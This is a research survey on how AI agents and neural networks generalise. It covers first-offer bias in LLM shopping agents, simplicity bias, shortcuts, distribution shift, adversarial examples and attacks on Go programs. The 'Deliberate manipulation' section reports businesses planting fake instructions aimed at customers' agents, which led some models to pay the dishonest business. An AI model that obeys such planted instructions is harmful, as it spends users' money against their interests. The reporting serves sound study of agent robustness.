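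Agents strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was only about 4.5-fold in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 with contractors (60% against 13.3%). They conclude that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better products. However, these acceptance rates don't show how much worse the accepted offers were.

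When the initial search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists include more unsuitable businesses, so the earliest offers are more likely to be poor.

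Their scoring rule shows how quickly this could become expensive. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price P, and any other purchase is worth nothing. Suppose an agent always pays for the first offer without checking it, and a share f of first offers meet the requirements. If suitable and unsuitable offers cost the same on average, the customer's average gain is

2P × f − P = P(2f − 1).

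Accepting the first offer is profitable only if the share of first offers that are suitable, f, is more than half. At f = 0.9, the customer gains 80% of the average price, but at f = 0.3 the customer loses 40% of it. Agents that check offers before paying would lose less. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so accepting early offers does little harm when someone else has already removed the bad ones.

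### Deliberate manipulation

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses describe themselves dishonestly. The descriptions claimed false credentials or popularity, spread fear about competitors, or contained fake instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but the more forceful fake instructions influenced Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

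Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best but still showed first-offer bias, accepting the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore exploit this bias without saying anything false.

Ordinary praise can also sway agents. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examined how agents choose software tools from public directories where providers write their own descriptions. Adding unverifiable praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in both models in the main experiment. The agents gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. A warning about sales language changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

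### Why do agents take the first offer?

The cause of first-offer bias is unknown. It could be a prior that models learned from cooperative text. In most written conversations, a person who answers a request is trying to help, so the first relevant answer is usually worth accepting. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they suspect a deeper limitation in how current models handle decisions that unfold over time.

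Limited search is another explanation. An agent that stops at the first acceptable option will favour whoever arrives first, whatever it assumes about sellers' motives. Li and colleagues' results give this some support. On their retail site with promotion switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time with low reasoning effort and 90.0% with high effort. They also wrote a procedure that makes the agent state the customer's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying. On the 2,112-product site, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80%. With the same procedure, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, succeeded on only 4.2% of the easier retail tasks, so an agent must also be capable of a longer search.

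But limited search doesn't explain everything. In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results. When the product was in its usual place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored position, they looked at it in all 60 trials and bought it in 48. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated trading, where the first offer in a market influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side, even though they could name any price. These agents weren't searching through options, but they may have reasonably treated the first offer as information about the goods' value.

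A preference for whatever comes first is also unlikely to be the full explanation. In Kireyev's hotel tasks, where the model saw all the options together, only five small or older models nearly always chose the first one listed. The other 23 responded to price, quality and other features. Bansal and colleagues found that their leading models had almost no preference for the business at the top of a search list, though the same models strongly favoured the first business to make an offer.

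Researchers could separate the explanations by telling an agent that exactly three offers will arrive and that waiting carries no penalty. An agent that had accepted early offers only to limit its search would then have no reason to take the first one. If the agent still took it, researchers could add that the fastest sellers tend to be the worst. If the agent then changed its behaviour, that would suggest it had been assuming good faith. If it didn't, that would point toward the difficulty with timing that Bansal and colleagues suspect.

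## Neural networks' preference for simple functions

Language-model agents may have learned from their training text to trust first offers. Neural networks also have a prior that doesn't come from data. Before training, a network with random weights is far more likely to compute some functions than others, and the likelier ones are simpler. Training then tends to produce a relatively simple function among the many that fit the data, a tendency called simplicity bias.

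Suppose a network is trained to predict temperature from the time of day, using three readings: 10° at 6:00, 12° at 8:00 and 14° at 10:00. A straight line fits them and gives 11° at 7:00 and 13° at 9:00. A curve that gives 14° at 7:00 and 11° at 9:00 fits them equally well, as do infinitely many others. A typical network will learn something close to the straight line. That is a good guess for temperature, which changes gradually, but would be a poor one for the number of people on a railway platform.

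### Measuring simplicity

One measure of a function's simplicity is compressibility. If a function gives yes-or-no answers, its answers to all possible inputs form a string of ones and zeros, and the function is simpler the more a compression program can shorten that string. A repeating string like 01010101 compresses far more than a random one. Another measure is frequency. A function can be split into slow and fast waves, much like a sound into low and high notes, and simple functions consist mostly of slow waves.

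A third measure, total variation, adds up the rises and falls in a function's output along a path from one training example to another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, calculate it at evenly spaced points x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on each path and average over many paths:

TV = average of ( |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + … + |f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)| ).

They first subtract the straight line joining the function's two end values, so a straight-line function scores zero. In the temperature example, the second curve's hourly values are 10, 14, 12, 11 and 14. Subtracting the line leaves 0, 3, 0, −2 and 0, so the total variation is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. For pictures, a path gradually blends one training picture into another.

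### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues separate the effect of a network's prior from the effect of the data in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their study of random weights. Their inputs were seven-digit strings of ones and zeros. There are 128 such strings, and about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to label each one yes or no.

A random network is much more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one, but there are many more complex functions. If K is the length of a function's compressed description in bits, the number of functions grows as 2ᴷ, while the probability of each one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. These effects cancel out, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias would make complex functions more likely overall. If the probability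 fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with descriptions 100 bits longer would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as numerous, and each would be 2⁹⁰ times less likely. Together they would be about 1,000 times as likely as the simpler ones.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the random weights from a wider range, which has this effect in networks with a particular S-shaped activation function. In the network with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most of the functions the network produced were complex because there were so many more complex ones.

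The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. When the correct function was simple, the weakly biased network made many more errors than the strongly biased one and usually learned a function that was too complex. The strongly biased network's advantage shrank as the correct function became more complex, and both did badly on very complex ones.

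Worse starting weights might have harmed training in some other way, so the researchers checked whether the prior alone could predict the results. They estimated a function's probability after training as proportional to

prior probability × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where ε is the share of inputs that the function gets wrong and m is the number of training examples. The second factor is the chance that the function fits all the examples. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Although the priors came from untrained networks, the calculation closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks found.

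Weakly biased networks also did worse on two standard sets of pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), but these were too large for the full calculation. The researchers could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so their experiments show that a much weaker bias is harmful, but not that the usual strength is best.

### Learning a prior for each dataset

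Teney and colleagues looked for tasks that are poorly suited to a simplicity bias of the usual strength. Earlier work had traced much of the bias to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This common activation function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney's team replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve of about 50 points joined by straight lines, which could take almost any shape.

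A program learned the curve for each dataset in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a small network from random starting weights without changing the curve. The outer loop tested that network on examples held back from training and adjusted the curve to reduce the network's errors. Each repetition used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so the curve had to help networks in general. The researchers then fixed the curve and trained new networks with it in the normal way.

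The learned curves made little difference to image classification. When the search began with a ReLU, it ended very close to the GeLU, a smoother curve that many networks already use. Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers had found a nearly ideal curve for these tasks by trial and error.

The researchers then used the same pictures for regression, where a network outputs a number. The network had to give the number of the picture's category, and the researchers rounded its answer to the nearest category number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

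| Pictures | ReLU | Curve learned on the same dataset | Worst result with a curve from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.7% | 79.7% | 57.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 16.1% | 22.6% | 18.2% |

More complex functions tended to be more accurate in regression, but not in classification. Regression needs some of this complexity because the category numbers are arbitrary. In CIFAR-10, cars are number 1 and trucks are number 9, so similar pictures require very different answers. The final column shows that a curve that suits one dataset can be much worse than a ReLU on another.

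Gains were larger on arithmetic with repeating patterns. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 27. Networks often memorize the training examples for such tasks long before they can answer new ones, a delay called grokking. With a learned curve shaped like a wave, networks learned this task about ten times faster. Across 22 algorithmic tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for networks with one curve learned on all the tasks together.

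On the house numbers, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned curves had different accuracies even when their functions were equally complex. The curves must also have changed something that total variation doesn't measure, so these gains don't prove that complexity was the only problem with the standard prior.

### Why tables are different

Teney and colleagues tested models on 16 real-world tabular datasets, which have rows and columns like a bank's customer records. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many short series of yes-or-no questions about individual columns.

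A preference for smooth functions works when similar inputs have similar labels. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if every pixel becomes slightly brighter. In a table, a small change in one number can change the label completely. Suppose a column numbers the days of the week from 1 to 7, and an office closes on days 6 and 7. The label changes only between days 5 and 6. A smooth function will tend to spread that change over the neighbouring days, while a decision tree can capture it with a single test of whether the number is greater than 5. The same table might also have a temperature column, for which a smooth response is better.

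Learned activation functions closed the gap between the networks and the trees. In the best networks, each column's numbers first passed through a separate learned curve. These networks sometimes beat the trees, and their functions, like the trees' functions, had sharp steps at particular values of a column. However, simple functions were best for some datasets, and ReLU networks did well on those. The networks were small and the researchers did not try to maximize scores, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the prior but does not establish which method is best for tables.

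### Shortcuts

A preference for simple functions helps a network avoid fitting random noise, but it can also make the network rely on shortcuts instead of what the task is about. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't part of the task itself, such as a blue sky in photographs of birds. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2023) cites a medical system whose pneumonia predictions depended on a metal token visible in the X-rays.

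It is hard to tell which features a network uses in ordinary photographs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) therefore used pictures made with two separate features, a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One category always paired a 0 with a car and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so a network could learn the categories from either half alone.

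Four widely used types of network all reached 100% accuracy, and all relied only on the digit. When the researchers randomly replaced the vehicles, the networks' outputs barely changed, but when they replaced the digits, accuracy fell to chance. The vehicles were also learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. An attacker could fool these networks by altering only the digit.

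Networks may choose the simple feature even when it is less accurate. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks to give one of two answers for each list of numbers. A single cut-off on one number gave the right answer 95% of the time. Any of the other numbers could give the right answer every time, but only with six cut-offs, because the two answers alternated across seven bands of values. The networks used only the number with the single cut-off and were right about 95% of the time. Without it, the same networks learned to use the others and reached 100%.

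*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The experiments show that a network can ignore a useful feature entirely, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

Nothing in Shah's training pictures indicates that the vehicle matters more than the digit. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues argue in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) that avoiding shortcuts therefore requires extra information, such as examples from a setting where the shortcut fails. They add that harder tasks are more prone to shortcuts, because an accidental pattern is more likely to be simpler than the intended one. Teney's 2025 experiments are consistent with the need for extra information. A learned activation function could steer networks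 toward the photograph in a similar collage, but the researchers had to learn the function using test pictures in which only the photograph predicted the category. With enough training, the networks still went back to relying mainly on the digit.

That relapse suggests that training, as well as architecture, contributes to the bias. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that in small networks the bias can become extreme late in training, as the error on the training data approaches zero.

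Collecting more data can help if the shortcut is less accurate than the intended feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the training labels:

total length = L + N × c.

Here L is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of training examples, and c is the average number of bits needed to specify each label given the rule's prediction. Suppose a network has to recognize water birds. The rule "look for water in the background" takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while a rule about the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The background rule gives the shorter total with fewer than 3,000 examples, and the shape rule does with more.

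A third rule might also use marks that reveal which camera took each picture, because some cameras were mostly in wetlands. If this rule takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per label, it becomes the best rule after 90,000 examples, and the network will then do worse on pictures from new cameras. Between those two training set sizes, simplicity bias keeps the network from relying on an unreliable clue.

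Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and small marks. Networks switched features at close to the predicted amounts of data (correlation 0.976), though gradually. On this theory, more data would not have helped in Shah's collages, because the digits already predicted every label and learning about vehicles would have made the description longer for no benefit.

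Dagaev and colleagues propose treating very simple solutions to hard problems with suspicion. They trained a large network on digits whose colours matched their labels. Its accuracy was 99.9% on new coloured digits but only 38.4% on ordinary ones. To discourage such shortcuts, they first train a very simple network and record the probability p that it assigns to the right answer for each example. They then weight each example by 1 − p when training the large network, so an example with p = 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one with p = 0.99. In tests on photographs with artificial shortcuts, the method reduced reliance on the shortcuts but slightly lowered accuracy when the shortcuts were still valid. Some simple features are reliable, however. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) notes that a simple feature may even be the best one available, so avoiding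 simple features in general will sometimes rule out the right answer.

### Simple in which terms?

One objection is that simplicity depends on how one describes the data. Adding hours looks irregular in a list of numbers, because 12 is followed by 1, but on a clock face it is a turn of the hand. The compression measure has the same weakness, since listing the inputs in a different order can make a regular string of answers look random. If the right description can make any function simple, a preference for simplicity predicts nothing until someone specifies the description. The same objection applies to arguments that an AI system will acquire whichever goals are simplest.

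The standard theoretical reply uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function's outputs. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function. But the choice of language can still affect which of two functions with short programs counts as simpler, because the fixed number may be larger than the difference in program length.

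The choice of measure may matter less in practice. In the supplement to their paper, Mingard and colleagues report that several measures largely agree for yes-or-no functions. These include compressibility, the length of the shortest logical formula and how often changing one input changes the answer. They knew of no such comparison for standard image datasets, so the agreement may not extend to images.

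Marty and colleagues avoid the problem by defining simplicity relative to the learner, so that a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. This definition is not circular, because it led to a prediction that could have failed. The researchers measured how quickly a network learned each feature by itself, with the others scrambled, and used the result to predict which one it would use when all were present. The drawback is that simplicity then depends on the network as well as the data. Teney's results on tables support this view, because the separate curves re-expressed each column in a form that suited the network.

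### Is the natural world simple?

Mingard and colleagues suggest that neural networks' success in science means their biases "recapitulate something deep about the structure of the natural world". They cite an argument by Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick that the laws of physics tend to produce mathematically simple relationships. They also cite estimates that MNIST digits vary in only about 15 independent ways, although each picture has 784 pixels, and that CIFAR-10 photographs vary in about 35, although each picture consists of 3,072 numbers.

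Teney's results and those of Mingard and colleagues can both be right if real data call for a strong preference for simplicity whose best strength varies from one dataset to another. The two groups are comparing different things. Mingard and colleagues ask why networks generalize at all, when nearly all the functions that fit their training data are useless on new cases. A function with a few sharp steps, the kind that suits many tabular datasets, is still vastly simpler than a typical function that fits the training data.

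The success of neural networks is weaker evidence that the natural world itself is simple. Researchers have spent decades adjusting networks to do well on images, as the search that rediscovered the GeLU illustrates, so the good fit could be due as much to that adjustment as to the images. People also choose which problems to give to networks and how to represent them, and the failures get less attention. Tables describe the real world too, and they contain sharp steps, although many of these come from human arrangements such as opening hours. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that much of the data people collect fits the kind of simple function that networks favor. Researchers could test the broader claim by running Teney's search on measurements of natural processes that played no part in the design of networks, and counting how often it finds something like a ReLU.

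## Image classifiers: new photographs and deliberate attacks

Teney and colleagues found that standard networks' preference for simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images, but this might depend on the particular pictures used for training and testing. Researchers have checked this by collecting new pictures and by altering old ones to cause mistakes.

### Rebuilding the test sets

A classifier's accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly in a test set, which researchers keep out of training. Two collections have long been standard: CIFAR-10, with ten categories of small pictures, and ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of larger photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same sources and gave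 the people selecting them the same instructions.

Every classifier was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the models ranked in almost the same order of accuracy, and the better ones tended to lose less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set was associated with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

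This pattern makes it unlikely that the drop occurred because researchers had adapted their models to the test pictures. They had compared models on the same pictures for almost ten years and kept the designs that scored best. If the models had become adapted to those pictures, the newest ones should have lost part of their lead on new pictures, but their lead grew. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation could still have caused a similar drop for every model.

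The researchers think it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. For ImageNet, paid workers looked at grids of candidate photographs and picked those that showed a given object. The researchers built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool. Accuracy averaged 12 points below its original level on the set that matched the rate at which workers picked the original photographs, and 2 points above it on the set of photographs that workers picked most often. Changing which correctly labelled pictures were included therefore moved accuracy by 14 points. But the pick rate doesn't fully explain the drop, because workers picked the photographs in the matched set slightly more often than the originals (73% compared with 71%).

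### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed the same regularity in many other natural shifts, including satellite images from later years and photographs from wildlife cameras at new sites. They trained more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on familiar data usually predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data very closely. When the two were plotted against each other for CIFAR-10, methods older than deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind only moved a model along this line.

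Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the classifier is more likely to be right when its skill is well above the difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve, then

accuracy = Φ(z), where z = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

Here s is the classifier's skill, μ and σ are the average and spread of the pictures' difficulty, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If new pictures are harder by a fixed amount but equally varied, z falls equally for every classifier.

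The table shows this distance for ImageNet, calculated from published accuracies. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the figures for Meta's DINOv3, a network with 7 billion weights. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) reports those for OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from the web. Recht and colleagues tested the others.

| Classifier | Original test set | Rebuilt test set | Points lost | Fall in z |
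|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| PNASNet (best in 2019 test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 60.9% | 5.9 | 0.16 |

DINOv3 lost fewer points than PNASNet, but its fall in z was about the same as AlexNet's. Most of the improvement since 2019 therefore comes from higher overall accuracy, because the same fall in z lowers accuracy by fewer points near the top of the scale. CLIP is the exception, with about half the usual fall in z. It was not trained on ImageNet, so it had less opportunity to learn that collection's peculiarities. CoOp, a method that tunes CLIP's text prompts on ImageNet pictures, raised its accuracy on both test sets but also increased its fall in z, to 0.20.

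### Natural shifts that break the pattern

Even when accuracy on new data rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data, the loss in accuracy can be large, and for some shifts there is no linear relationship. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Networks that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one, so testing only on the familiar hospitals could not have shown which networks would work there.

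Shortcuts can cause failures like this. *SpurBreast* (2025) built training sets of breast scans in which the strength of the scanner's magnet predicted the diagnosis. Networks scored close to 100% on held-back scans with the same pattern but about 50% on test scans. With shortcuts based on ethnicity or menopause status, accuracy stayed above 70%.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data. To fit a mislabelled picture, a network has to use some irrelevant detail, and that detail may change in new data.

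### What broader training data has changed

Networks trained on large collections from the web do much better on older tests of natural shift. One such test, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. The CLIP model in the table scores 47.8% on it and DINOv3 scores 86.9%. On sketches of ImageNet objects, they score 46.1% and 71.3%. DINOv3 is a far larger model, so training data can't explain all of the improvement.

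Some of these gains may come from training on similar distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so distortions that were new to earlier networks are no longer new. It introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. A large network that was 99.8% accurate on undistorted pictures in 16 categories scored 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers.

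The task was also hard for people. In a laboratory test with 19 participants, the best networks matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people did better on the most severe version of a distortion that cut pictures into bent vertical lines. Networks and people often made mistakes on different pictures. Broader data has therefore helped even with distortions it doesn't contain, but a single network can still lose more than half its accuracy on truly unfamiliar images.

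Errors in ImageNet make small differences in accuracy hard to interpret. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked all 50,000 pictures in the original test set and found about 12% of the labels wrong. They also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in the rebuilt set are wrong. Since both sets contain errors, these findings don't explain why accuracy fell from the original set to the rebuilt one.

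Networks trained on ImageNet may have learned some of its labelling errors. On correctly labelled photographs of a single kind of object, the specialized network EVA-02 was right 97% of the time, compared with 81% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. When the original label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the corrected label 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4.

### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change can be too small for people to see. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, shows how this is possible:

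score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose the pictures have 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A picture of a cat scores 0.8. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the classifier answers "dog". If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01.

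Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel. The boundary between cats and dogs is a flat surface in that space, and this cat lies 0.8 units from it. By comparison, two unrelated pictures that differ by 0.3 at every pixel are 30 units apart. The cat is only 0.8 units from the boundary along the most direct path, and reaching it in a random direction would typically take about 80 units or more.

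Such a classifier can be very accurate on natural pictures. Suppose pictures of cats score 0.8 on average and pictures of dogs −0.8, and that pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using a single pixel, the classifier would identify the animal correctly 51% of the time, but using all 10,000 it would be correct 99.6% of the time. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, accuracy falls to 25%, and a change of 0.02 reduces it to almost zero. Real pixels are not independent and neural networks are not linear, but many small effects can add up in a network too.

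### Bugs or features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise because networks use patterns that predict the right answer but that people can't see. Researchers had long regarded these examples as flaws in the networks. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it agrees with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker may make. The score in the cat and dog example is useful but not robust, because its average for cats falls from 0.8 to −0.2 under attack.

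To test the idea, they slightly altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that an ordinary network put each one in a different category, then gave each picture that category as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection seemed mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal pictures with the correct labels.

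| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new categories chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with new categories set by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The networks must have learned something from the alterations that also holds in natural pictures. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns.

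Gabriel Goh replied that the alterations might carry traces of features that people can see, and found that these traces could explain a small part of the accuracy when the new categories were random. The fixed rule avoids this problem. If it relabels every dog as a cat, a network that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats and will do badly on normal pictures. The 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence, even though it is the lower figure.

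Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not work this way. They fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

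Other replies question what the hidden patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are not as useful as ordinary image features. Its stricter test of usefulness is whether a network can learn good general-purpose descriptions of pictures from the patterns alone. Both are compatible with the main result, which requires only that the patterns predict the labels in this kind of data and that small changes can reverse the patterns.

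### Accuracy under attack

Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to these attacks. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), a classifier trained on a condensed version of CIFAR-10 correctly classified 69.8% of normal pictures. One attack reduced its accuracy to 0.86% and another to 0.06%.

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against it. Developers have also tried this with Go programs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four leading ImageNet networks trained this way. The test attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods, and may change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range.

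| Network | Weights | Normal pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The larger networks did better on both measures, so scale may help, though the smallest also had a shorter and simpler training schedule. Even Swin-L mislabelled more than a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise have labelled correctly. DINOv3, with no special defence, lost only about 8% of its correct answers when it was switched to the rebuilt test set.

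Accuracy on new photographs is an average over whatever pictures turn up. Accuracy under attack counts a picture as correct only if the classifier also gets right the most harmful altered version that the attack can find. A network can be right on nearly all the pictures close to a photograph and still fail on the one that an attacker looks for, so its accuracy can fall by only a few points on new photographs but collapse under attack. Natural shift can be just as harmful, as it was for the tumour networks that did no better than guessing at a new hospital, but that takes an unlucky change in the data, whereas an attacker can cause the failure at will.

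Training a network to resist attacks does not necessarily help it classify new photographs. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, and its accuracy was almost exactly what they would have expected from its original test score and the results of the other networks.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 pictures with an image generator, choosing each so that two adversarially trained networks gave it different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be half because every choice matched exactly one network of the pair. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a better test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the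 time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Suppose that the cats and dogs in the linear example also have differently shaped ears, and that ear shape identifies the animal 90% of the time. Tiny pixel changes can't alter ear shape, so a classifier that uses only ears is 90% accurate with or without an attack. The pixel classifier is 99.6% accurate on normal pictures and 25% on attacked ones. Training for accuracy alone would favour the pixels, but the ears are the better choice if more than about 13% of pictures come from an attacker.

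Robustness reduces accuracy in this example because the robust clue is less reliable than the fragile ones. If ear shape identified the animal every time, a classifier could be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case like this, in which ordinary training finds a perfectly accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

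In practice, adversarial training has nearly always reduced accuracy on normal pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the most robust was 93.6% accurate on normal pictures and 75.3% accurate under attack, while the best ordinary network was 99.5% accurate on normal pictures. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on normal pictures than ordinary networks of the same or the closest standard design. The true loss may be larger, because the ordinary networks in this ImageNet comparison used older training recipes than the best available.

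Of the 184 networks with a comparable ordinary version, only two were more accurate than that version on normal pictures, each by about 0.4 points. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested against these per-pixel attacks, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one came closest to the best ordinary network, with a gap of 4.3 points. Newer training methods can raise both kinds of accuracy together, but slowly. In one set of comparisons in *Robust Alignment* (2026), a new method improved on the best of four older ones by at most 0.32% on normal pictures and 0.46% under AutoAttack.

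Human vision is some evidence that a classifier can resist attacks without losing accuracy on normal pictures. A change that people can't see doesn't make them mistake a cat for a dog, so a single system can have human-level accuracy on both normal and attacked pictures. It is less clear whether a robust network could reach the 91% that EVA-02 scores on ImageNet, because some of that accuracy may depend on patterns that people don't use.

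## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

Programs that play the board game Go can be fooled, even though they learn mainly from games against an opponent and so might be expected to be more robust than image classifiers, which are usually trained without one. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that plays Go poorly but beats KataGo more than 97% of the time.

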